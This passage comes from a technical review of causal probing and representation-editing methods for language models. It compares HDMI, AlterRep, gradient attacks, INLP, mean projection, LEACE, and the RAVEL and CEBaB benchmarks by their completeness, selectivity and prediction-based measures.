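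HDMI subtracts the source word's score because two forms of one verb probably have similar weights, so pushing the state toward "lock" alone would also raise the score for "locks". Khorasani and colleagues prove that, for an edit of a given length, moving along d raises the margin as much as possible. Moving along the weights for "lock" raises it only cos θ times as much, where θ is the angle between those weights and d. For example, if the two words' weight vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6, cos θ is about 0.45. The margin would even shrink if the weights for "locks" were exactly twice those for "lock", because the score for "locks" would rise twice as fast.

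An experiment on Llama is consistent with the proof. Raising only the target word's score gave a completeness of 0.74 and a reliability of 0.78. The full method, which also subtracts the source word's score, gave 0.94 and 0.87. Selectivity was 0.81 with both methods, so the subtraction made the edit more complete with almost no loss of selectivity.

### Results on the Wikipedia sentences

Khorasani and colleagues compared HDMI with AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on the same Wikipedia agreement data that Canby and colleagues used. The table gives completeness (C), selectivity (S) and reliability (R) for edits to the last layer.

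| Method | Llama C | Llama S | Llama R | Pythia-70M C | Pythia-70M S | Pythia-70M R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

A second table in the paper gives different scores for PGD on Pythia-70M (0.54, 0.41 and 0.47). These match the Llama scores to four decimal places, so they are probably a copying error. HDMI leads by a wide margin with either set of scores.

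The comparison with AlterRep on Llama is the most useful one, because the two methods changed the target property almost equally and HDMI did less damage to other properties. On Pythia-70M, AlterRep reached nearly perfect completeness but much lower selectivity. A weaker edit might have balanced the two better, but Khorasani and colleagues tried only two values of α, 0.1 and 0.5. They ran HDMI at a single strength, so its scores may not be its best either, and they don't show how its selectivity falls as completeness rises.

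The selectivity scores are not directly comparable with those of the five-model study, which scored only sentences with a second noun. Khorasani and colleagues scored every sentence by adding a third value, "no second noun". If about five in six sentences have no second noun, as in the earlier study's data, the average depends mostly on whether the probe still predicts "no second noun" after the edit. A selectivity of 0.95 on those sentences and only 0.10 on sentences with a second noun would average 0.81, which is HDMI's score on Llama. The published average therefore doesn't rule out serious damage to the encoded number of a second noun such as "keys".

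### Why FGSM does so much worse here

In the five-model study, FGSM's reliability was between 0.92 and 0.96 on every model except BERT. It was 0.934 on Pythia-160M, but only 0.61 here on Pythia-70M, the most similar model. Khorasani and colleagues attribute the other methods' uneven results to the quality of the interventional probe. The two setups differ in several other ways, and what follows is inference from the published numbers.

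The third value of the non-target property explains little of the difference between FGSM's reliability on Llama and on Pythia-6.9B, the model closest to Llama in size. That difference is more than 0.5, whereas the third value would lower the reliability of an edit that wiped out both properties by only 0.10, from 0.50 to 0.40. The third value also has no effect on completeness, which was 0.58 on Llama but at least 0.91 on Pythia-6.9B.

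Poor validation probes are also an unlikely cause, because all four methods were evaluated with the same probes. HDMI scored high on both measures, and AlterRep's reliability was within the range that Canby and colleagues found across their five models. The problem seems specific to the gradient methods, so the remaining possible causes are the strength setting ε and the probe that guides the edit.

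Khorasani and colleagues tried ε values of 0.5, 1 and 10. In BERT, the best value was 0.112. The size of the numbers in hidden states varies between models, so 0.5 isn't necessarily too large for Llama, but it is a coarse starting point. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, and changing each by 0.5 moves the state a distance of 32. A step that is far too large could wipe out both properties. An edit that does this scores 0.5 and 0.33, close to FGSM's 0.58 and 0.33 on Llama.

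FGSM failed differently on Pythia-70M. It left the non-target reading almost untouched but had a completeness of only 0.44, so the edit seems to have gone in an unhelpful direction instead of too far. A weak interventional probe is the more natural explanation here. Probe accuracy was above 90 percent in most experiments, but the interventional probe was only about 70 percent accurate for some tasks on Pythia-70M. Khorasani and colleagues therefore gave it a larger share of the data for training, which helped.

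Testing smaller values of ε on Llama would be an easy way to check the first explanation. Until someone does, I would not read these results as evidence that HDMI is more reliable than a well-tuned gradient method. FGSM's scores on GPT-2 and the three larger Pythia models are all higher than HDMI's 0.87 and 0.89, though they come from different models and a different non-target property.

### The CausalGym suites

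The other test data come from CausalGym, a benchmark whose suites each cover one grammatical phenomenon. The sentences come in pairs that are identical except for the target property. For example, "John walked because" should continue with "he", and "Jane walked because" with "she". Khorasani and colleagues use each pair in both directions, so one edit should change "he" to "she" and another should change "she" to "he".

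The non-target property is the most recent preposition among the last 12 tokens, with five possible values: none, "of", "in", "with"/"by", and any other preposition. This is easy to label automatically but a poor test of the damage that matters most. In an agreement sentence like the one about the boy, an edit that also made "keys" singular would have perfect selectivity as long as the probe still classified "with" correctly.

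In some suites the measure seems to test nothing at all. Selectivity is exactly 1.0000 for all four methods on both models in four of the twelve suites, which makes 32 perfect scores. The suites cover:

- subject-verb agreement across a relative clause
- reflexive pronouns after a relative clause
- pronoun gender
- words like "any" that need a negative context

The preposition probably has the same value, likely "none", in every sentence of these suites. Otherwise, four such different edits would be unlikely to all leave the probe's output unchanged to four decimal places. A probe trained on only one value would learn to output that value for any hidden state, so even replacing the state with random numbers would give a selectivity score of 1. In suites with a prepositional phrase before the predicted word, where the preposition should vary, nearly all the selectivity scores are below 1.

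When selectivity is always 1, reliability depends on completeness alone. Those four suites can show whether an edit changed the target property, but not what else it changed.

They are also the four suites where HDMI ties with another method for the highest reliability on Llama. HDMI is the most reliable method on three of the remaining eight suites, and another method beats it on the other five. Its clearest loss is on one of the filler-gap suites, which test sentences where a word such as "what" stands in for a phrase missing later in the sentence, as in "I know what the boy locked".

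| Method | C | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| FGSM | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| PGD | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The non-target reading can change here, since two of the methods changed it a lot. HDMI's completeness is already at its maximum, so using fewer than 30 steps might have done less damage. The damage could also come from the choice of words. If the source and target words differ in more than the tested property, the direction between them will carry those other differences into the hidden state.

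The Pythia-70M results are better evidence for doing without a probe. HDMI is outperformed in only one suite, and in the suites for "any" and for reflexive pronouns after a relative clause, it has a completeness of 1.00, while AlterRep, FGSM and PGD all have about 0.50. Each pair appears in both directions, so the probe-based edits may have pushed every state toward the same value.

### Changing the prediction by construction

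A researcher can't use HDMI in the same way as the other methods to find out whether a model relies on a property. HDMI is designed to raise "lock" above "locks", and at the last layer enough steps will always succeed, because each step raises the margin by the squared length of d. The same procedure could raise "banana" above "locks", so the new prediction wouldn't show which properties of the sentence the model uses.

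Suppose a model with the simplified hidden state ignores the subject and chooses the verb only by the nearest noun, so that its preference for "locks" equals the second number in the state. "The boy with the key" has the state (2, 2), and four HDMI steps change it to (2, −2). The model now prefers "lock", as a model that relied on the subject would after a successful edit, but the state still represents the subject as singular. Only the validation probe would show the difference, with a completeness of 0.12 and a selectivity of 0.14.

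Khorasani and colleagues judge HDMI only by validation probes, not by the model's output, which is the right choice for this method. Its completeness of 0.94 on Llama shows only that the direction separating two verb forms in the output layer also changes the subject number that the probe predicts. We would expect this if the model's choice of verb form depended on the subject's number.

But the validation probe could instead be detecting which verb form the model is about to produce, not the subject's number. The last hidden state is used to predict the next word, and in ordinary sentences the right verb almost always agrees with the subject, so a probe trained on such sentences could score well this way. HDMI would then change the upcoming verb, and the change in the probe's output would look like a change in the subject's number. Sentences where the model predicts the wrong verb form could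 help separate the two explanations, because there the subject's number and the upcoming verb disagree.

Other research from 2026 raises the same general concern. In *FLIP*, Juanico and Atienza edit the final hidden state of models that process both images and text. They point out that a change in behavior after an internal edit is ambiguous, since the model may be using the image better, becoming unstable or getting worse. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue more broadly that causal interpretations of language models often go beyond the evidence, and that causal inference can specify what counts as a valid mapping from a model's activations to higher-level structures. HDMI assumes one such mapping, from the difference between two words to a property of the sentence.

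HDMI uses the output layer's weights instead of a probe, which avoids two problems. A probe's boundary may not match how the model itself uses a property, and each new property needs another labeled dataset and another probe. HDMI's steady results on both models suggest that this approach has practical value.

The argument is strongest when the goal is to control what a model writes. In causal probing, a separate probe has the advantage of defining the property independently of the prediction under study, so the experiment can fail, and a failure can be informative if the edit was complete. HDMI lacks that independence. It also works only for properties that show up in the choice between particular next words, and it still needs labeled data for the validation probes that check the edit.

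A variant of HDMI for text editing looks several words ahead and adjusts earlier hidden states so that a requested word becomes more likely later. In one example, a user asked to change "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy taking his bag. The model wrote "her", kept "the boy", and began the next sentence with "She". Khorasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the hidden state had come to encode the new gender. However, "her" was already in the text, and that alone could have led the model to write "She".

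HDMI could provide stronger evidence if researchers computed the edit from one pair of words and tested it on another. An edit based on "is" and "are" might also make "themselves" more likely than "himself" in a sentence that calls for a reflexive pronoun. Because the edit is not computed to produce that second change, the change would suggest that both predictions use a shared representation of number. Khorasani and colleagues describe a version that adds up the margins of several words, such as "are" and "were" against "is" and "was". A simple first test would be to leave some of those words out of the calculation and test the edit on them.

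## Tests that look at the model's predictions

HDMI is built to change the model's prediction, so a changed prediction is not evidence in its favor. The six probe-based methods only try to change the property a probe detects, so the model's own output is a useful check on them that needs no validation probe. If BERT chooses the verb by the subject's number, an edit that changes how BERT represents that number should also change the verb.

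This check requires knowing in advance that the model uses the property. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because the researcher can't tell whether the model uses the property without already knowing that the edit works. Subject-verb agreement is a good test case because the grammar is simple and BERT almost always gets the agreement right.

### Lost accuracy on the agreement task

Before editing, BERT gives the correct verb form the higher probability in 98.62 percent of test sentences. Canby and colleagues edit the final layer's representation of the subject's grammatical number, measure accuracy again, and compare the drop with each method's scores. More complete edits lower accuracy more, and the counterfactual methods can bring it close to zero.

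This gives some support to the completeness measure. The validation probe and BERT's output layer read the same hidden state but were trained separately, so the probe is probably picking up information that BERT uses.

Lost accuracy is a crude measure, though, because the ideal result depends on the goal of the edit. The following estimates assume that BERT relies only on the subject's number, and they use the fact that about 70 percent of the subjects are singular.

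| Effect of the edit | Expected accuracy (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Flips the number of every subject | 1 | 97 |
| Removes number, and BERT picks a verb form at random | 50 | 49 |
| Removes number, and BERT defaults to the singular | 70 | 29 |
| Makes every subject plural | 30 | 68 |
| Destroys the whole hidden state | 30 to 70 | 29 to 68 |

Even if every method worked perfectly, the counterfactual methods would lower accuracy two or three times as much as the removal methods. The counterfactual methods also have higher completeness on BERT, so part of the trend across methods comes from comparing edits with different goals. Comparing one method at several strengths avoids this problem, and accuracy still generally falls as the edit gets stronger.

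For a removal method, accuracy doesn't show whether the edit worked or destroyed the representation, because BERT is left guessing either way. A counterfactual method is easier to judge. If accuracy falls well below 30 percent, BERT can't be giving the same answer everywhere, so the edit must be pushing singular and plural subjects in opposite directions. The near-total loss of accuracy is therefore the most convincing part of this evidence. But it reveals little about selectivity, because an edit that flipped the number of both "boy" and "keys" would produce the same wrong verb.

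The gradient methods are most reliable at ε = 0.112, but they lower accuracy most at larger values. BERT's output layer may need a larger edit than the validation probe does before it treats the subject as plural. If so, a researcher who picks the most reliable strength may see only part of the effect on the model's behavior. Larger edits could also lower accuracy by damaging more of the other information in the state, but this explanation seems less likely because general damage alone would leave accuracy near chance, not near zero.

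### Amnesic probing and random deletions

Elazar and colleagues designed amnesic probing for the harder case, where nobody knows whether the model uses the property. They run INLP until a new linear probe is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label, and then measure how accurately BERT predicts words.

Any large deletion could lower accuracy, so a test called the control over information deletes the same number of directions as INLP, but chooses them at random. If the random deletion lowers accuracy as much as INLP does, the drop after INLP is not evidence that BERT was using the property.

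The table shows the results when BERT's input includes the word it has to predict. Without any deletion, its accuracy is about 94 percent. The fine-grained part-of-speech set has 45 labels and the coarse set has 12. Named-entity labels mark the names of people, places and so on.

| Property | Directions deleted | Accuracy after INLP (%) | Accuracy after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
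| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Elazar and colleagues have good evidence that coarse part of speech matters to the model's predictions. Removing it with INLP lowers accuracy by 32 points, while a random deletion of the same size lowers it by fewer than 5. They also conclude that dependency labels matter, but the evidence for this is much weaker. INLP deleted 738 directions from a 768-dimensional state, and deleting that many at random lowered accuracy nearly as much.

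In a second run, BERT had to predict masked words, which lowered its starting accuracy to 57 percent. This time, deleting dependency labels left accuracy at 4.67 percent, and so did the random control. That is probably the floor, because BERT predicts the same common word every time if nothing is left in the hidden state. Once both deletions reach the floor, comparing them can't show whether BERT used the property.

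The kinds of errors BERT makes are more informative than the total number. In the masked run, deleting coarse part of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 percent and on determiners, such as "the", from 82 to 17 percent. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 percent. Random deletion hardly affected determiners. Indiscriminate damage would be unlikely to produce this pattern. It makes sense as a loss of part-of-speech information, which narrows a determiner to a few candidates but still leaves thousands for a noun.

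The random control only partly checks selectivity. It can reveal damage that any deletion of that size would do, but not damage to a correlated property. Suppose INLP's directions for the subject's number also encode the number of "keys", and the model uses both. Deleting those directions will then do more harm than deleting random ones, and a reader relying on the control will take all of that harm as evidence that the model uses the subject's number.

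The control doesn't measure completeness either. To measure it, Elazar and colleagues rely on the linear probe that determines when INLP stops, so information in a nonlinear form can remain undetected.

### Giving the label back

The other control tests selectivity more directly by returning the deleted label and retraining the output step. Elazar and colleagues attached the label to the edited state as a vector of 32 numbers. Accuracy rose from 12.31 to 92.68 percent for fine-grained part of speech and from 83.14 to 96.06 percent for named entities, but recovered to only 74 percent for dependency labels.

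Retraining itself adds 3 to 4 points, so full recovery means reaching about 97 or 98 percent, not 94. The result for fine-grained part of speech is about 5 points below that, so deleting this property probably also removed some other information.

The test is also easy to pass. A label with 45 possible values can't identify one word among tens of thousands, so an accuracy of 92.68 percent means that most of the information about the word's identity was still in the edited state. BERT's original output layer could hardly use that information, but the retrained layer could. In causal probing the model is frozen, so information it can no longer read is effectively lost. A validation probe isn't retrained either, so it matches this setting more closely.

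### Comparing INLP with mean projection and LEACE

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated three of these experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (June 2025). They tested whether LEACE and mean projection, which delete fewer directions than INLP, would give clearer results.

Mean projection is the simpler of the two because it doesn't train a probe or repeat any steps. For each label, it takes the average hidden state of the words with that label and subtracts the average for all other words. Each difference gives one direction, and a single projection removes all these directions. In the earlier example where the two nouns agree in two thirds of sentences, the averages differ along (3, 1), so mean projection would turn the boy's state into (0.8, −2.4), the same result as one round of INLP with the tilted probe.

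The next table gives BERT's word accuracy in percent, again when it can see the word. The starting accuracy is 94.12.

| Edit | Dependency labels | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Random, as many as mean projection | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
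| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |
| INLP, label returned | 87.06 | 92.23 | 96.56 |
| Mean projection, label returned | 96.75 | 96.81 | 96.80 |
| LEACE, label returned | 96.58 | 96.83 | 96.79 |

For two of the three properties, random deletion did more harm than INLP, so INLP failed the control. Mean projection and LEACE passed it every time. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that these two methods remove the target property more precisely, and they recommend trying mean projection first because it needs less computation. With masked words, INLP again failed for the same two properties and the other methods passed.

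A further comparison supports them without a random control. After each deletion, they trained a new linear probe to look for the property. For dependency labels, the probe was right 9.73 percent of the time after INLP and 14.33 percent after mean projection or LEACE. Always guessing the most common label would be right 11.44 percent of the time, so all three methods had removed almost everything a linear probe could find. But BERT could still produce the right word about 80 percent of the time after mean projection and 87 percent after LEACE, compared with 9 percent after INLP. So most of INLP's damage was not needed to hide the property from a linear probe.

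The results after returning the label support the same conclusion for two properties. INLP was about 10 points below the other methods for dependency labels and 5 points below for fine-grained part of speech. For coarse part of speech, the gap was about 0.2 points, which is too small to matter in a single run.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also report how much accuracy each edited model gained from the label, but the final accuracy is easier to interpret. Attaching the label requires changing BERT's output step, and that change alone lowers accuracy to between 0 and 6 percent. LEACE does slightly worse than INLP on coarse part of speech when measured by the gain, but only because its accuracy is higher before the label is added.

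### When the random control is too harsh or too easy

INLP's failures on the random control look less serious given how much each deletion removed. For dependency labels, INLP produced 779 directions in a state with 768 numbers, so they could not all be independent. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the rank of the edited states, which is the number of independent directions left in them, and found that INLP lowered it from 739 to 110.

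Random directions almost never overlap in this way, so deleting 779 of them leaves nothing. This fits the control's accuracy of 4.67 percent, the apparent floor from the earlier study. For fine-grained part of speech, the control deleted 765 random directions and left at most 3 dimensions, while INLP left 122. In both cases where INLP failed, the control had deleted nearly the whole state.

A fairer control would delete as many independent directions as INLP did, which is 617 for fine-grained part of speech. In the original study, deleting 585 random directions left BERT with 56.47 percent accuracy, and deleting 738 left it with 12.31 percent. If accuracy falls fairly steadily between those points, deleting 617 would leave it above 40 percent. INLP's 14.60 percent would be much lower than the control's accuracy, so INLP would pass.

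INLP also passed the test on fine-grained part of speech in the original experiment but failed it in the repetition, although its own effect was similar in both (12.31 and 14.60 percent). It ran for 13 rounds before stopping in the original and 17 in the repetition, a difference that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute largely to random factors such as the initial weights. With four more rounds, the control fell from 56 to 5 percent.

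For mean projection and LEACE, the control is instead too easy to pass. These methods need to delete only 12 to 45 directions, and deleting that many at random never lowered accuracy by more than half a point, so any edit with a noticeable effect would pass. Deleting 41 directions by mean projection also changed the state more than deleting 41 random ones, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.83 compared with 0.97. (A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the state's direction had not changed.) Comparing each edit with a random one that moves the state equally far would be more informative.

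In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) had already shown that small deletions can give misleading results. They studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs where two known properties together determine the answer. In one RoBERTa model, INLP lowered a linear probe's accuracy for the combination of these properties from 64 to 21 percent, but the model's accuracy stayed at about 80 percent. When they used INLP to delete the answer itself, the probe's accuracy fell from 78 to 41 percent, while the model's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

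By the usual logic of amnesic probing, the model doesn't use information about the answer when it makes its prediction. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the hidden state holds this information redundantly and that INLP removed too little of it. They set aside nonlinear information because they describe the model's final classification layer as linear. But RoBERTa's standard classification head has a nonlinear step before that layer, so it may be able to use information that a linear probe can't find. Under either explanation, the deletion was incomplete and the linear probe didn't detect the remaining information.

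The effect also varied between models. A second RoBERTa model, trained further on related data, lost 16.5 points when INLP deleted the answer, so testing only that model would not have revealed a problem with the method.

Rozanova and colleagues propose the reverse of amnesic probing, which they call mnestic probing. They keep only the directions that INLP found and measure how quickly accuracy recovers as they add directions. Accuracy rose much faster with the directions for the answer and for the combined property than with random ones, so the experiment detected what amnesic probing had missed, at least for these properties. For one of the two underlying properties alone, accuracy didn't rise much faster than with random directions.

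The random runs varied widely. Sometimes as few as 3 random directions were enough to match the original model's accuracy, and sometimes they left accuracy far lower. Comparing INLP with a single random draw can therefore mislead by chance, so several draws would be safer.

### How the results compare with validation-probe scores

INLP appears to have opposite faults under the two kinds of test. In Canby and colleagues' results on BERT, it had a selectivity of 0.78 but a completeness of only 0.33, so its main problem was that it removed too little of the target property. In the 2025 comparison, the main problem was that it did too much damage.

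The number of directions deleted can explain most of the difference. Canby and colleagues found INLP most reliable when it deleted 8 directions and never deleted more than 40, while Dobrzeniecka and colleagues deleted between 240 and 779. INLP goes from weak to destructive with more rounds, which fits the tradeoff measured with the validation probes. Amnesic probing runs INLP until a linear probe fails, which pushes it toward the destructive end whenever a property has many labels.

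For properties with two labels, INLP stops much earlier and may leave the edit incomplete. This casts doubt on the finding that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries, even though a probe can read them. INLP deleted only 22 to 36 directions in those experiments, about as many as in Canby and colleagues' tests, where a multilayer probe could still read the subject's number. Rozanova and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that INLP probably removed too little information to affect the predictions. The unchanged accuracy of 94 percent could therefore mean either that BERT ignores phrase boundaries or that the edit was incomplete.

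Prediction tests have an advantage in earlier layers because the final prediction reflects any repair by later layers. When BERT could see the word, deleting coarse part of speech did the most harm in layer 11, where the drop was 41 points larger than for a random deletion. When the word was masked, the most important layers were around layer 3 and layer 12. Linear probes could detect part of speech in every layer of the unmasked version, so they did not show that layer 11 mattered most.

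The results for mean projection and LEACE are harder to interpret in terms of completeness and selectivity. BERT's accuracy stays high after these edits, which could mean that they spare other information or that they leave some of the target property behind. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested for the target property only with linear probes, and BERT's output step includes a small nonlinear layer that might use information those probes missed. Returning the label doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model that still had part of the property would recover at least as well as one that had lost all of it.

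Canby and colleagues included neither method in their comparison. Running a multilayer validation probe on the same edited states would show which explanation is right. If the probe could still detect part of speech after LEACE, the method's apparent gentleness would be partly due to low completeness.

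## Tests against inputs that really differ in the property

The agreement tests on BERT did not measure what it predicts when the subject really is plural. For many sentences, a researcher can measure this by rewriting the input. Changing "the boy with the keys" to "the boys with the keys" makes the subject plural and leaves the second noun alone. The unedited model's prediction for the new sentence shows how a successful edit to the hidden state for "boy" should affect the verb.

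A real counterfactual can also show that an edit goes too far. Suppose the plural sentence, with "boys", has the simplified hidden state (−2, −2). AlterRep with α = 4 moved the state of the "boy" sentence to (−4, −4), overshooting the real plural state on both nouns. Yet the edit's completeness was 0.98, higher than the 0.88 that the real plural sentence would get.

### Borrowing a value from another input

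In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) apply a version of this idea to facts that a language model has learned. Their benchmark covers five types of entity, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates, each with at least four attributes. A city's attributes are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The researchers test edits on Llama2-7B, using entities and prompts for which it gives the right answer at least 94 percent of the time.

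Each edit copies part of the hidden state from one input into another, which is called an interchange intervention:

h' = h − (part of h along the chosen directions) + (part of the source state along the same directions)

Copying from the boys' sentence along the tilted probe direction from the earlier example, (3, 1), turns the boy's state into (−1.6, −3.2). The copied part comes from a real state, but the combined state still differs from the real counterfactual, (−2, −2), because the direction also carries some information about "keys".

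Suppose the target attribute is a city's country, and the edit copies the country part of the state from "Tokyo is a large city" into a prompt about Paris. The model should now complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", but it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". Two scores measure this:

- **Cause** is the share of prompts about the target attribute where the model gives the source city's value.
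- **Isolation** is the share of prompts about the other attributes where the model still gives the original city's value, averaged over those attributes.

The combined score, Disentangle, is the arithmetic mean of the Cause and Isolation scores. If an edit changes the country in 80 of 100 cases and leaves the language unchanged in 40 of 100, Cause is 0.8, Isolation for language is 0.4, and Disentangle is 0.6.

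Canby and colleagues call this framework "broadly analogous" to their own, but say that interchange methods need minimal pairs, meaning inputs that differ in only one property. RAVEL's pairs can differ in many properties. Paris and Tokyo differ in every attribute, and there is no real French-speaking Paris in Japan to use instead. The benchmark takes a value from a real input and uses labels to determine the right answers, so it never runs the model on a true counterfactual input.

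### How the methods rank

One of RAVEL's methods, RLAP (relaxed linear adversarial probe), finds its directions with RLACE's minimax game, then copies the part of the state along those directions instead of deleting it. RLAP is the RAVEL method most similar to the six methods in the five-model study.

Four other methods train on the model's answers. DAS (distributed alignment search) searches for directions that make the model give the source entity's value, and DBM (differential binary masking) chooses individual numbers in the state to copy. MDAS and MDBM also train the edit to leave other attributes unchanged.

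The last two methods represent the hidden state as a set of features and then use a linear classifier to choose which features to copy. In PCA (principal component analysis), the features are the directions in which hidden states vary most. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that represents each state with a large set of features, few of which are active at once.

The table gives scores in percent for entities that were not in the methods' training data. Huang and colleagues do not report harmonic means, but these can be calculated from their results for each type of entity.

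| Method | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 | 47.4 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 |
| MDBM | 46.8 | 60.7 | 53.7 | 52.8 |
| DBM | 43.3 | 61.0 | 52.2 | 50.7 |
| RLAP | 38.3 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 46.5 |
| SAE | 29.2 | 67.9 | 48.6 | 40.9 |
| PCA | 53.1 | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.8 |

RLAP ranks fifth of seven. It gave the model the new value in 38 percent of cases, and about 41 percent of the answers about other attributes were no longer right. On familiar entities with new prompts, its Disentangle score was 50.9, slightly above DBM's 49.8 but far below MDAS's 65.6.

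Because Disentangle is an ordinary average, an edit that changes nothing scores about 50. By this measure, RLAP is roughly as good as leaving the model alone. Using the harmonic mean instead also changes the ranking. MDAS falls from first to fourth on new entities because it rarely changes the target, though it stays first on new prompts, with 61.0 against RLAP's 50.3. (The researchers chose each method's settings to maximize Disentangle, so some methods might do better if tuned for the harmonic mean.)

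The benchmark scores the model's answers, so the comparison also favors methods that train on those answers over RLAP, which trains only on the attribute labels. As with HDMI, an edit trained to produce a certain answer may do so without changing the property. Testing on new entities and checking the other attributes make this less likely but don't rule it out.

Still, RLAP's results show how far reading a property can be from controlling it. On new prompts about familiar cities, a linear probe identified the country almost perfectly. Yet RLAP's edit to the country had a Cause of 84.7 percent and an Isolation of only 22.4, so it usually changed the other attributes too. The probe may have learned to recognize each city and memorized its country. Copying the directions it used would then bring over much of Tokyo's identity, including its language. On new cities, the probe's accuracy fell to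 78 percent. (These accuracies are for layer 7, while the edits to cities were in layer 16.)

RAVEL includes no gradient methods and no AlterRep, so it can't test the finding that nonlinear edits are usually more reliable. It does show a similar tradeoff. As the copied share of the state's dimensions grew from about 1 percent to about half, Cause generally rose and Isolation generally fell.

### When one fact follows from another

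All five supervised methods, including RLAP, had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. The methods used different training objectives, so the difficulty probably comes at least partly from how Llama2-7B stores or uses these facts. This result is better evidence for an unavoidable tradeoff than anything in the agreement experiments.

But the language may also change for another reason. If the model computes the language from the country in a later layer, even a perfect edit to the country will change the language too. This would lower the Isolation score, even though the new language follows correctly from the new country. A validation probe at the edited layer could help tell the two cases apart, because it reads the state before the model computes the language.

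Some of the overlap arises because most time zones in the data begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai". An edit that changes a city's continent is therefore likely to change its time zone as well.

### What each yardstick can miss

| | Completeness and selectivity | Cause and Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| What they read | A validation probe's probabilities | The model's answers |
| Data needed | Sentences labeled for each property | Prompts about each attribute that the model answers correctly, plus source inputs |
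| Partial changes | Count in proportion to their size | Count only if the answer changes |
| Errors they can miss | Changes that the probe can't detect, and repairs by later layers | Damage that no prompt asks about, and new answers produced without changing the property |

Suppose an edit to Paris's country lowers the probability of "French" from 0.95 to 0.50, and every other language remains much less likely. The model still answers "French", so Isolation is perfect. If a validation probe showed the same shift, selectivity would be only about 0.55. The probe is more sensitive here, but it may also respond to changes that make no difference to the model.

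As in the other tests on predictions, an unchanged answer is ambiguous without a measure of completeness. But a high Cause score is stronger evidence that an edit affects something the model uses, which a probe alone cannot show.

### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to a true counterfactual. Paid workers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews to change only one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise). For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals.

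They then trained models to predict each review's star rating. The real effect of a change is the model's output for the rewritten review minus its output for the original. An explanation method has to estimate this effect from the original review, and its error is the average distance between the estimated and real effects.

These tests include only one of the six methods from the five-model study, INLP. Its estimate is the change in the model's output after it removes an aspect from the hidden state. The next table compares INLP with random guesses and with a simple baseline, which uses the model's output for another real review that has the desired aspect labels. Lower values are better, and a direction error of 1 means the estimate points in an unrelated direction.

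| Model | Direction: INLP | Direction: similar review | Direction: random | Size: INLP | Size: similar review | Size: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | 0.74 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

On BERT and RoBERTa, INLP was as good as any method at estimating the direction of an effect, but worse than random guessing at estimating its size. On GPT-2, it gave no useful information about direction. This matches INLP's very low reliability on GPT-2 in the five-model study, although the tasks are too different for the agreement to mean much.

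The size errors arise partly because INLP is a removal method. It can estimate what happens when a review no longer mentions the food, but the benchmark also includes changes from bad food to good. In BERT, changing bad food to good raises the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, compared with 1.00 for removing the complaint, but INLP gives the same estimate for both. The formula in Abraham and colleagues' paper also uses a classifier trained on the edited states, whereas causal probing keeps the model frozen. Elsewhere, however, they describe INLP as acting on the original model.

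A wrong estimate may mean that INLP left some information about the food in the state, or that it damaged information about the service. The benchmark combines both kinds of failure into one error, so the error doesn't show which occurred.

The rewritten reviews aren't perfect counterfactuals either, so even real inputs can have a selectivity problem. Independent raters agreed with the intended aspect label in 99 percent of cases, but that doesn't show that everything else stayed the same. In one pair, "this is a HOTEL restaurant" became "this is an extremely loud restaurant", which adds the noise but also removes the mention of the hotel.

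### Replaying the same random choices

Side effects are harder to measure in longer text, because a language model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities. Two runs can differ even without an edit. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate this randomness from the model's calculations:

next word = the word with the highest (model's score + random number)

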